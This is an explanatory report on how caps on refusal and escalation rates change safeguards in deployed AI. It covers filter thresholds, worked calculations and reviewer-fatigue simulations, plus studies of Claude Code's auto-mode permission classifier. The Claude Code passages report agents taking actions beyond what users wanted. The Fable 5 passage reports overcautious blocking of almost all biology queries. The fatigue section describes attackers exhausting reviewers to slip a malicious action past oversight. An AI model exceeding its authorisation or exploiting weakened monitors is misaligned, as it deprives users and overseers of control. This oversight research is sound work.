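# How targets for refusal and escalation rates change the safety behavior of deployed AI

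## What refusal and escalation targets measure, and who sets them

Refusal and escalation targets are numerical limits on how often an AI system may refuse a request or hand a case to a person. A company might require its chatbot to refuse fewer than 2% of messages, or to finish at least 80% of customer conversations without involving staff. Managers set such targets to control costs and to avoid blocking customers unnecessarily. These limits also affect the system's safeguards, because refusing requests and handing cases to people are two of the main ways a deployed system prevents harm.

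*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical arrangement at the British bank NatWest, which built an assistant for customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The assistant asks questions over several turns, sorts the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, and routes the customer to the right team. The bank uses language models from outside companies (the team tried versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT) and steers them with written instructions rather than further training.

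### The path of a request

Suppose a NatWest customer writes that she does not recognise a payment. A filter checks her message first. NatWest uses the filter that comes with Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and adds its own rules against requests for unauthorised products, questions about the bank's internal processes, and messages in any language but English. A *block* occurs when a component separate from the model, such as this filter, stops a request or an output. The English-only rule blocks a message in Polish whether it comes from a fraud victim or an attacker.

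If the message passes, the model reads it along with the bank's instructions, which include a list of prohibitions. The model itself may decline the customer's request, which is called a *refusal*. A second filter then checks the reply for problems such as invented facts.

*Escalation* means that the system passes a case, or an action it proposes, to a person for a decision. At NatWest, another component looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs them elsewhere, for instance to a specialist team's phone line. Atreya and colleagues report that more than 90% of these hand-offs were right (precision) and that the system caught more than 90% of the cases that called for one (recall). They measured this with a set of trigger phrases, so the system may perform less well than these figures suggest when distressed customers use other words.

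A single escalation rate also combines different kinds of escalation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates chats that exceed the system's abilities, chats in which the system detects frustration, and chats in which a worker steps in unprompted. When the system handed over a chat because of its technical limits, customers' ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of fully human chats. When it handed over a chat after detecting frustration, ratings were 0.928 points lower.

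Instead of blocking a request outright, some developers use a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models. A classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories, checks for dangerous biology. When it flags a request, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less able to help someone develop a weapon. Other blocks have no fallback. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

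Companies use these words differently, which affects what gets counted. Anthropic's technical documentation also calls a classifier's block a "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block arrives with a machine-readable code, while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. A customer who counts only the codes will miss the model's own refusals.

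Most filters give each item a risk score and block or escalate the item if its score reaches a *threshold*. A *false positive* is a harmless item that the system blocks or escalates, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or escalates. A *miss* is a harmful item that it lets through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. Developers sometimes deliberately set it low to reduce misses. Anthropic uses the term *safety margin* for the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks for this reason, and its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* warns customers that benign technical work will sometimes trigger the filters. The number of errors of each kind also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful.

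Customer-service departments tend to measure the *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person, rather than the escalation rate. A target of at least 80% containment is therefore a 20% limit on escalation. Decagon's *Chatbot containment rate*, a glossary page from a seller of customer-service AI agents, counts a session as contained if the agent deals with the issue, if the customer indicates satisfaction, or if the session ends without a request for transfer. The last condition is generous because, as Kaizo's *What Is Containment Rate?* points out, a customer who gave up counts the same as one whose problem the agent solved.

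### Who controls which setting

The *developer*, such as Anthropic, trains the model, and the *deployer*, such as NatWest, puts it to use. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but it calls the developer a "provider" and allows one organization to be both. A bank that builds an assistant on a purchased model and runs it under its own name would be both the provider and the deployer of that assistant.

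Between them the two parties hold the settings that a target can act on.

| Setting | Who usually holds it | What loosening it means |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training and built-in classifiers | Developer | Blocking or declining a narrower range of requests |
| Choice of model | Deployer | Picking a model that declines or escalates less |
| Threshold of a configurable filter | Deployer, within the seller's limits | Requiring a higher score before a block |
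| System prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) | Deployer | Telling the model to decline or hand over less often |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Deployer, where the developer permits it | Training on examples in which the model goes ahead |
| List of cases that must go to a person | Deployer | Striking categories off the list |
| Number of reviewers | Deployer | Fewer people, or less time for each case |

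The filter threshold is probably the easiest of these to change. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and says the filters block content rated medium or high by default. Any customer can move the threshold to low or high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking, and only existing "managed" customers can apply. In Bedrock, customers choose a filter strength from none to high for each category of harm and can choose to record detections without blocking anything, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*.

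"High" is the most lenient ordinary setting on Microsoft's filter but the strictest on Amazon's. Microsoft's filter grades content by severity, whereas Amazon's, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, grades it by the system's confidence that it is harmful. Loosening Microsoft's filter therefore lets through the least severe of the content it had blocked, while loosening Amazon's lets through the content flagged with the least confidence, some of which may be severe.

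Routine customer complaints can put pressure on this setting. On Microsoft's support forum, for example, one customer reported that its bots could not process valid customer information. Varshney (2025), a moderator, traced the problem to the default medium threshold and pointed the customer to a custom filter. Such a change can resolve the complaint without anyone measuring how much harmful material the default had been blocking.

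Deployers have less say over a classifier that the developer runs. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, based on the model's capabilities. Customers choose what happens after a block. Businesses using the API must turn on fallback to another model themselves, and can either accept Anthropic's recommended model or name up to three from a permitted list.

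The deployer often writes the rule for when an AI agent should hand a conversation to a person. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent platform* defines the escalation rate as the percentage of conversations escalated to a human agent. In one of Google's agent-building tools, that rate depends on the deployer's instruction about when to mark a session as escalated, for example when the customer asks for a live agent. A narrower instruction lowers the rate even if just as many customers want a person. However, Google's dashboard lets a company distinguish abandoned conversations from resolved ones.

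Changing the model can move the escalation threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the point at which language models pass a decision to a person instead of acting on their own prediction. This implicit threshold differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. The tasks were simple two-way predictions with known costs, so the exact gaps may not carry over to a bank or a hospital. Still, a deployer who swaps one model for a cheaper one from the same family could change how often cases reach staff without changing any escalation setting.

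The law leaves staffing to the deployer. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* page distinguishes oversight measures that the provider builds in from those that the deployer carries out. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remain free to organise their own resources. Article 26 sets no number of reviewers and no minimum time per case. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

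### Why organizations set limits

Staff time is the most obvious reason. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) considers a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing attempts. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate sends analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day, as many as there are phishing emails. At 1.5%, the number rises to about 750, which increases the wasted work by half. The extra false alarms may also wear down the analysts' attention, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

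Delay matters too. Atreya and colleagues describe NatWest's existing manual process as slow and stressful for customers and staff. A customer who has just lost money to a scam gains nothing from waiting in a queue if a machine can send her to the right team immediately.

High refusal rates also drive some users away and give those who stay worse help. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and has said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Few products carry risks that severe, and a shop whose assistant refuses ordinary questions will lose customers for little gain in safety. Users who are wrongly refused can also be harmed, for example when they need help understanding their symptoms or a lab result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how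 Anthropic wants its models to behave, states that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and treats overcaution as a risk just as real as harmfulness.

These reasons are legitimate. A system that blocked every message would catch every harmful one but be useless to its users, so any sensible design needs some limit on blocking.

### Two kinds of cap

The difficulty lies in what the limit counts. The simplest measure is a raw rate. OECD's *Reject Rate*, an entry in a public catalogue of metrics that the organisation hosts but does not vet, divides the number of rejected queries by the total number of queries. Take two systems that each receive 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful:

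- System A blocks 45 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, a rate of 5%.
- System B blocks 5 harmful requests and 45 harmless ones, a rate of 5%.

Systems A and B have the same raw rate, but A misses 5 harmful requests, while B misses 45 and obstructs nine times as many innocent users. The catalogue entry includes the caveat that the rate needs context, a breakdown by subgroup and type of input, and companion measures such as the rate of harm.

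A *cap on total blocks* limits how many requests the system blocks or escalates, whether or not they are harmful, such as "block no more than 5% of requests". A *cap on false positives* limits only how many harmless requests it blocks or escalates, such as "block no more than 1% of harmless requests". While harmful requests stay rare and steady, a company may hardly notice which cap it has adopted. But if attackers double the harmful requests from 50 to 100, a cap of 50 total blocks lets at least 50 of them through, however accurate the filter is. A cap on false positives still allows the filter to stop all 100.

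A cap on false positives can also let more harmful items through. When Bista and colleagues applied a 1% cap to an email filter built on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, the false-positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%. The share of phishing and spam that the filter caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%, so it missed about twice as much. A filter that better distinguished good mail from bad could recover that loss under the same cap. But if the cap is on total blocks and there are more harmful items than permitted blocks, some will get through however accurate the filter is.

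One reason to choose the cruder cap, on totals, is that it needs only a log, whereas counting false positives requires someone to establish which items were harmless. Bista and colleagues set their threshold with 2,000 emails already confirmed as legitimate, and their guarantee holds only while new legitimate mail resembles that sample. The other reason is capacity, since a team that can read 200 cases a day cannot read 400, even if all 400 are genuine. Limits based on staffing therefore tend to become caps on totals, even when the original complaint was about false alarms.

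A limit binds when the system would exceed it without changes. The company can then hire reviewers or build a better classifier, possibly without making the system less safe. It can also raise the threshold for refusing or escalating, make the prompt less strict, fine-tune the model to decline less, shorten the list of cases that must go to a person, or give reviewers less time per case. Any of these can meet the target, and several cost almost nothing. It therefore matters which change the company makes and whether anyone would notice any harm the system then fails to stop.

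## Calculations and models: what a cap does to detection and to reviewers

Raising the threshold is often the easiest way to meet a cap, and a small calculation can estimate how much harm the system then misses. Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and a classifier gives each one a risk score. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and those of harmful requests follow one with mean 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

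At a threshold of 1.5, the system catches 69% of harmful requests and blocks 6.7% of harmless ones. Because harmless requests are 99 times as common, they account for about 6,610 of the 7,300 blocks per 100,000 requests. The system blocks 7.3% of all traffic, and nine in ten of those blocks are mistakes, so a manager has good reason to complain.

If the manager caps total blocks at 2% of traffic, the threshold has to rise to about 2.15. The system then blocks about 1,560 harmless requests, a quarter as many as before, but it catches only 44% of the harmful ones. Each day, 250 more harmful requests get through. For each of these, the system avoids blocking about 20 harmless requests.

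### When attacks increase

If the harmful share of traffic rises to 3%, the threshold of 2.15 would block about 2.9% of all traffic. That exceeds the cap, so the company has to raise the threshold again, to about 2.35, and the share of harmful traffic blocked falls to 36%.

| Situation | Threshold | Total blocks | Harmless blocked | Harmful caught | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, 1% harmful | 1.50 | 7,300 | 6,610 | 690 (69%) | 310 |
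| 2% cap on total blocks, 1% harmful | 2.15 | 2,000 | 1,560 | 440 (44%) | 560 |
| 2% cap on total blocks, 3% harmful | 2.35 | 2,000 | 910 | 1,090 (36%) | 1,910 |
| Cap on false positives, 3% harmful | 2.15 | 2,850 | 1,530 | 1,320 (44%) | 1,680 |
| Better classifier, 2% cap on total blocks, 1% harmful | 2.25 | 2,000 | 1,230 | 770 (77%) | 230 |

Any useful classifier blocks a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. When harmful requests replace harmless ones, total blocks therefore rise at any given threshold, and a company already at its cap has to loosen the system to stay under it. Loosening the system lowers the share of harmful requests it catches, and the bell curves affect only the size of that drop. When 10% of requests are harmful, the 2% cap reduces the share caught to about 18%, close to the 20% that a perfect classifier could reach under the same cap.

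A company could easily overlook this decline. The number of harmful requests it blocks rises from 440 to 1,090 as attacks triple, so a dashboard that counts blocks would show an improvement. Misses rise from 560 to 1,910 but appear on no dashboard.

Suppose instead that the manager had capped false positives at about 1.6% of harmless requests. This cap also puts the threshold at 2.15 at first, but the two caps have different effects when attacks increase. Under this one, the threshold stays at 2.15 because the scores of harmless requests have not changed, and the system still catches 44% of the harm. Total blocks rise from 2,000 to about 2,850. Harmful requests account for all of the increase, since the number of harmless blocks falls slightly. But if people have to read each blocked request, they now have over 40% more to read.

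### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones, whereas a better classifier can reduce both errors. If the company improves its classifier so that harmful requests score 3 on average instead of 2, the share of them caught under the 2% cap rises from 44% to 77%, assuming 1% of requests are harmful. Without a cap, the old classifier caught 69% and blocked more than three times as many requests.

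Under the cap on total blocks, an attack reduces this gain. If the harmful share rises to 3%, the better classifier's catch rate falls to about 58%, because correct blocks then use up most of the 2,000 allowed. The cap on false positives would keep the threshold at 2.15, and the classifier would catch 80% at either harmful share.

The email filters that Bista and colleagues tested show both kinds of change on real data. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked once per email for the probability that the email was malicious, and it gave only 10 distinct answers across the whole collection. A threshold can only fall between two of those answers, so small adjustments were impossible. A threshold chosen in the usual way had a false-positive rate of 1.5% and caught 88.7% of phishing and spam. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% required a threshold with a rate of 0.1%, which caught only 56.4%.

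Rescaling the scores did not help, because it left the emails in the same order, but improving the scores did. In a separate run with some randomness in the model's answers, averaging three scores per email instead of using one raised the catch rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Averaging required three times as many model calls. A manager who looks only at the false-positive rate would see no difference between the two versions.

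### Where the threshold should be

Decision theory offers two standard ways to choose a threshold, and they correspond to different kinds of target.

The older problem in machine learning is what to do when one error costs more than the other. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold from those costs. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p) × F on average, and letting it through costs p × M. Blocking is at least as cheap whenever

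p ≥ F / (F + M).

If a miss is 36 times as bad as a false positive, the system should block any request with at least a 1-in-37 (2.7%) chance of being harmful, even though most such requests are harmless. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to decline a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

In the worked example, a request at the original threshold of 1.5 has a 2.7% chance of being harmful, so that threshold suits a company that considers a miss 36 times as bad as a false positive. The 2% cap raises the threshold to 2.15, where a request has a 9% chance of being harmful. That threshold is right only if a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false positive. By adopting the cap, the manager has given missed harm less weight, perhaps without realising it.

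The rule and the cap also move the threshold in opposite directions when attacks increase. Once 3% of requests are harmful, a score of 1.5 corresponds to a 7.8% chance of harm instead of 2.7%. Elkan's formula for this correction holds as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. A company that still considers a miss 36 times as bad as a false positive should lower its threshold to about 0.95. The cap on total blocks raises it to 2.35, which would be right only if a miss were about twice as bad.

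The cost rule has its own problems in deployment. At a threshold of 0.95, the system would block 19% of all traffic, and the rule doesn't account for whether the company has enough staff to deal with that. The rule also requires a number for how bad each error is, which is difficult to set for a rare disaster. And it requires scores that behave like probabilities. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and for these recommends finding the threshold by testing on real data.

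Many organizations set a maximum false-positive rate instead of estimating what each kind of error costs. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost ratio that such a limit implies. They used a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with the stated goal of catching as much fraud as possible while flagging at most 5% of honest applicants. Applying Elkan's rule to the resulting threshold, they found that the limit treats a missed fraud as about 18 times as costly as a wrongly rejected applicant. They add that a different classifier would give a different ratio under the same 5% limit, even though the bank's real costs would not change.

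A fixed limit of this kind is known as the Neyman-Pearson formulation, after two statisticians who studied the same problem in hypothesis testing. It chooses the rule that makes the miss rate as low as possible while the false-positive rate stays at or below a limit, usually written α:

minimise the miss rate, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α.

The best rule blocks the requests whose scores are most common among harmful requests relative to how common they are among harmless ones. In the worked example, that ratio rises steadily with the score, so a single threshold is enough. A 5% limit puts the threshold at about 1.65, the same value as in the bell-curve example in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), and the system catches 64% of harmful requests.

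This formulation fits a cap on false positives exactly. It does not include the base rate, which is why the threshold stayed at 2.15 when attacks tripled. It does not fit a cap on total blocks, because α, the permitted false-positive rate, then depends on how many people are attacking the system. In the example, α falls from 1.6% to 0.9% as attacks grow.

The weakness of the Neyman-Pearson approach is that it puts no limit on misses. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, illustrate this with COMPAS, a data set on whether defendants reoffend. They limited one type of error to 25%, and the other was well above that. Where the two groups overlap heavily, even someone who knew both distributions perfectly could not keep both types of error within such a limit while deciding every case.

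Their remedy is to leave the uncertain cases undecided and refer them for further assessment. The system blocks above an upper threshold, allows below a lower one and escalates whatever falls between. It limits both error rates among the cases it decides, and within those limits it escalates as few cases as possible. (How much data such a guarantee requires is a matter for the later discussion of setting targets.)

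Suppose the company in the worked example wants a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a miss rate of 10% among the requests that the system decides by itself. By this method, it would have to escalate about 39% of all traffic, or 39,000 requests a day, to human reviewers with the original classifier, and about 3.5% with the better one. If it capped escalations at 5%, it could meet both standards with the better classifier, but with the original it would have to give up at least one. Outsiders are less likely to check the miss rate than the false-positive rate.

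### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

The calculations so far have treated the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, one person sets the target and another has to meet it, and the second may be paid or promoted for doing so. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job.

One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills. They do not measure curiosity or the ability to write and speak well, so a teacher with a test-score bonus has a reason to neglect those. In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer sees a measure of only the first. If that measure contains no error, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

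B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ describes how much harder each task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ describes how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. The best bonus equals the full value of the measured work if the tasks do not compete (C₁₂ = 0), and is smaller if they do. For example, if the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one, the best bonus is a quarter of the measured work's full value when C₁₂ / C₂₂ is a quarter, and zero when the ratio is a third.

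Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any care. The contractor has to divide effort between the two, and any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from care. The owner therefore does best with a fixed fee, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk.

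The parallel with blocking targets is fairly close. The company can count total blocks in a log, and wrongly blocked customers complain, but missed harm often leaves no trace in its records. A product team rewarded for a low block rate is therefore measured on how little it blocks but not on how much harm it catches, which is the filter's purpose.

A worker in the model neglects the unmeasured task because time is short, but raising a threshold takes a team almost no time. It also directly worsens the unmeasured number while improving the measured one, so the distortion could come faster than the model predicts. However, a piece rate would keep rewarding further reductions, while a team that has reached a 2% cap gains nothing by going down to 1%. The damage therefore has a limit unless managers keep tightening the target.

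The fixed-fee result also assumes that workers do some useful work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That may be true of a salaried safety engineer. It is less plausible for a company that sells chatbots and loses money on each wrongly blocked customer, because the commercial pressure would remain after the internal target was removed.

The argument weakens as missed harm becomes easier to measure, because in the model the case for rewarding one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay piece rates often check quality carefully. The equivalent here would be below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of requests that scored just under the threshold. Where such checks are impractical, the theory suggests giving responsibility for the block rate and control of the threshold to different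 people.

### A reviewer who tires

In the worked example, a block was final. Suppose instead that the system escalates every request above the threshold, and reviewers decide which ones to stop. A cap on escalations could then improve safety, because reviewers with fewer cases may read each one more carefully.

In the example, reviewers receive 7,300 cases containing 69% of the harm at a threshold of 1.5, and 2,000 cases containing 44% of it at 2.15. For the 2% cap to stop more harm overall, reviewers must become at least 57% better at recognising harmful cases when their load falls. If they recognise 95% of them at the lighter load, they must have recognised less than about 60% at the heavier one. Raising the threshold only to 1.75 cuts the load to about 4,600 cases, and reviewers then need to improve by about 15% to make up for the harm that no longer reaches them.

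Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds the tiring reviewer into a simulation. The setting is an AI coding agent whose proposed actions, such as installing software or deleting files, may need a person's approval. A guard scores each action from 0 to 100, allows it if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

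r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Over a run of 125 reviews it averages just under 50%.

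Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that he had labeled by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as requiring a block. He chose many difficult cases, including disguised commands and harmless actions that look alarming. He then varied the threshold and measured the share of dangerous actions that the guard allowed or the tired reviewer approved.

| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate that lets least danger through | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
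|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. The best rate is still high, though, and these figures don't support a limit of, say, 5% or 10% on escalations. At a capacity of 25, moving from full escalation to the best rate cut the danger let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity to 50 helped more, cutting it from 42% to 22%.

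Turan says this result comes from a simulation without human reviewers and follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. He did not fit the slope, the floor or the capacities to human data. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real ones, so Turan thinks the simulation underestimates how much danger gets through. He claims only that more escalation helps up to a point and then hurts.

Even the shape depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. In this model, a completely exhausted reviewer still stops 20% of dangerous actions, whereas nobody reviews an action that the guard allows. Escalating an action therefore never makes that action more dangerous. Any damage comes from tiring the reviewer before a more dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could read the highest-risk actions first, additional low-risk ones would come last and could not weaken any earlier review,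 so escalating everything would stop at least as much danger as any other policy. A bank can often sort a day's worth of alerts this way, but a coding agent that waits for permission at each step cannot.

Reviewer fatigue also changes the cost rule's conclusion. Turan counts allowing one of the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If reviewers never tired, that ratio would favour escalating almost everything, and in his data the guard could avoid all misses only by escalating nearly every safe action too. That calculation gives every false alarm the same small weight. Once reviewers tire, the thousandth false alarm does more harm than the first, because it also makes them more likely to overlook the next real danger.

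An attacker could exploit this. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. A guard that escalated 88% of routine actions quickly exhausted the reviewer, and after 50 harmless actions the attack succeeded 40% of the time. A guard that escalated 26% kept the reviewer alert for about 100 harmless actions before attacks began to succeed. By 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard. Limiting false alarms thus doubled the number of harmless actions the attacker needed, but it did not stop a persistent attacker.

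People may also disagree about what counts as a false positive, which complicates any cap on them. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45, so a guard that escalated everything would have almost twice as many false positives by the first set of labels as by the second. These were simulated opinions, and human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

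### The earlier models

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a system called FALCON two months earlier. FALCON comes from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Earlier systems of this type treated the person as equally accurate all day.

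For each image in a series, FALCON decides whether the AI or the person should classify it. Each image passed to the person adds one to a running count of their workload. As the count rises, the simulated person's performance first improves slightly during a warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. The system learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy over the whole series, so it can leave a moderately difficult image to the AI to keep the person fresh for a harder one later. It also works within an upper and a lower limit on how many images the person receives, whereas a cap on escalations sets only an upper limit.

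The advantage of this approach grew with fatigue. Using a set of everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues trained each system for the fatigue pattern being tested and measured its accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the person. FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 points when the person hardly tired, by 3.8 under normal fatigue and by 5.0 when the person tired rapidly. When the person hardly tired, dividing the work gave no gain over leaving all of it to one of them. Under normal or rapid fatigue, dividing it was more accurate than using either the AI or the person alone.

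Zhang and colleagues simulated their reviewers too, assuming that every image is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. To compare this with real behaviour, they used one fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Reversing a decline of that size would improve detection by about 18%. In the worked example, that would be barely enough to justify raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.75, and much less than the 57% improvement that the 2% cap requires.

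The other model that Turan builds on includes limited capacity but not fatigue. Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts among an AI classifier and nine simulated analysts, each of whom can take a fixed number. The analysts' error rates vary from alert to alert but do not rise with workload. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors within the capacity limits.

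DeCCaF reduced that cost by 8.4% on average relative to competing methods. In the scenario with a 5% false-positive rate and an implied cost ratio of about 18 to 1, it reduced the cost by 15% compared with assigning the same alerts at random to a team with the same capacity. It did no better than random assignment when false positives had a very low cost and there were few alerts. Still, a company whose reviewers are at full capacity can sometimes reduce its errors by changing who reads which case, without raising the threshold.

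## People who review alerts: experiments and outcome studies

Many real reviewers miss most of the danger from the start, unlike the simulated reviewers in these models, who begin a session alert and become less reliable as cases pile up. The number of cases is only one of the reasons. Researchers have studied this among programmers who approve an AI agent's actions and doctors who receive drug warnings. Breast screening also provides a count of the cancers that appear after a woman has been told she is clear, while the other settings mostly lack a comparable count.

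### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission first, so every permission request was an escalation. In August 2026 Anthropic began to switch the default to *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides whether riskier actions can go ahead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

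Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind this change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

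The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, so using them as a second check after auto mode would have raised detection by about half a percentage point.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

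A limit on escalations is meant to prevent this kind of decline, and a fall from 17% to 5% is large enough to justify one. In the worked example, the 2% cap reduced the share of harm that reaches reviewers from 69% to 44%. If reviewers stop 5% of the harmful cases they see at the heavier load and 17% at the lighter one, the cap raises the share of all harm stopped from about 3.5% to 7.5%, so more than 92% still gets through.

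The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that did better. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and might have read the prompts more carefully at their own jobs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized that command's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

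Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The settings users choose are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many users had in effect set their own cap on escalations, often with nothing to check the actions they no longer saw.

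The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up far less often than permission prompts and determine much of the work that follows. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% rate does not measure how much danger they notice. Still, it suggests that they read some requests, and that a company could make better use of their attention by asking them to approve fewer, larger decisions.

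### When a classifier takes over

Cutting escalations improves safety only if something competent decides the cases people no longer see. Auto mode's classifier runs a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking, then a slower check on whatever the first one flagged.

Anthropic measured both stages on real actions. On 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, adding the slower check cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with that check could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The company accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. It described auto mode as "arguably" a regression for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

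In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, focused on such cases, using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had permitted. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because some kinds of action never reached the classifier. It also blocked about a third of the harmless actions it did check. The paper attributes the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". Its figures cover only the classifier, and human reviewers might have done better or worse on the same tasks.

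Automated permission checkers seem to make far fewer errors when they have clearer information about what the user has authorised. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the checkers in Claude Code and two competing products, which missed 67% to 92% of actions outside the user's instructions. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had permitted, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions. The share of permitted actions that they wrongly blocked also fell, from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%. The samples were small, with 24 to 84 out-of-scope actions per product.

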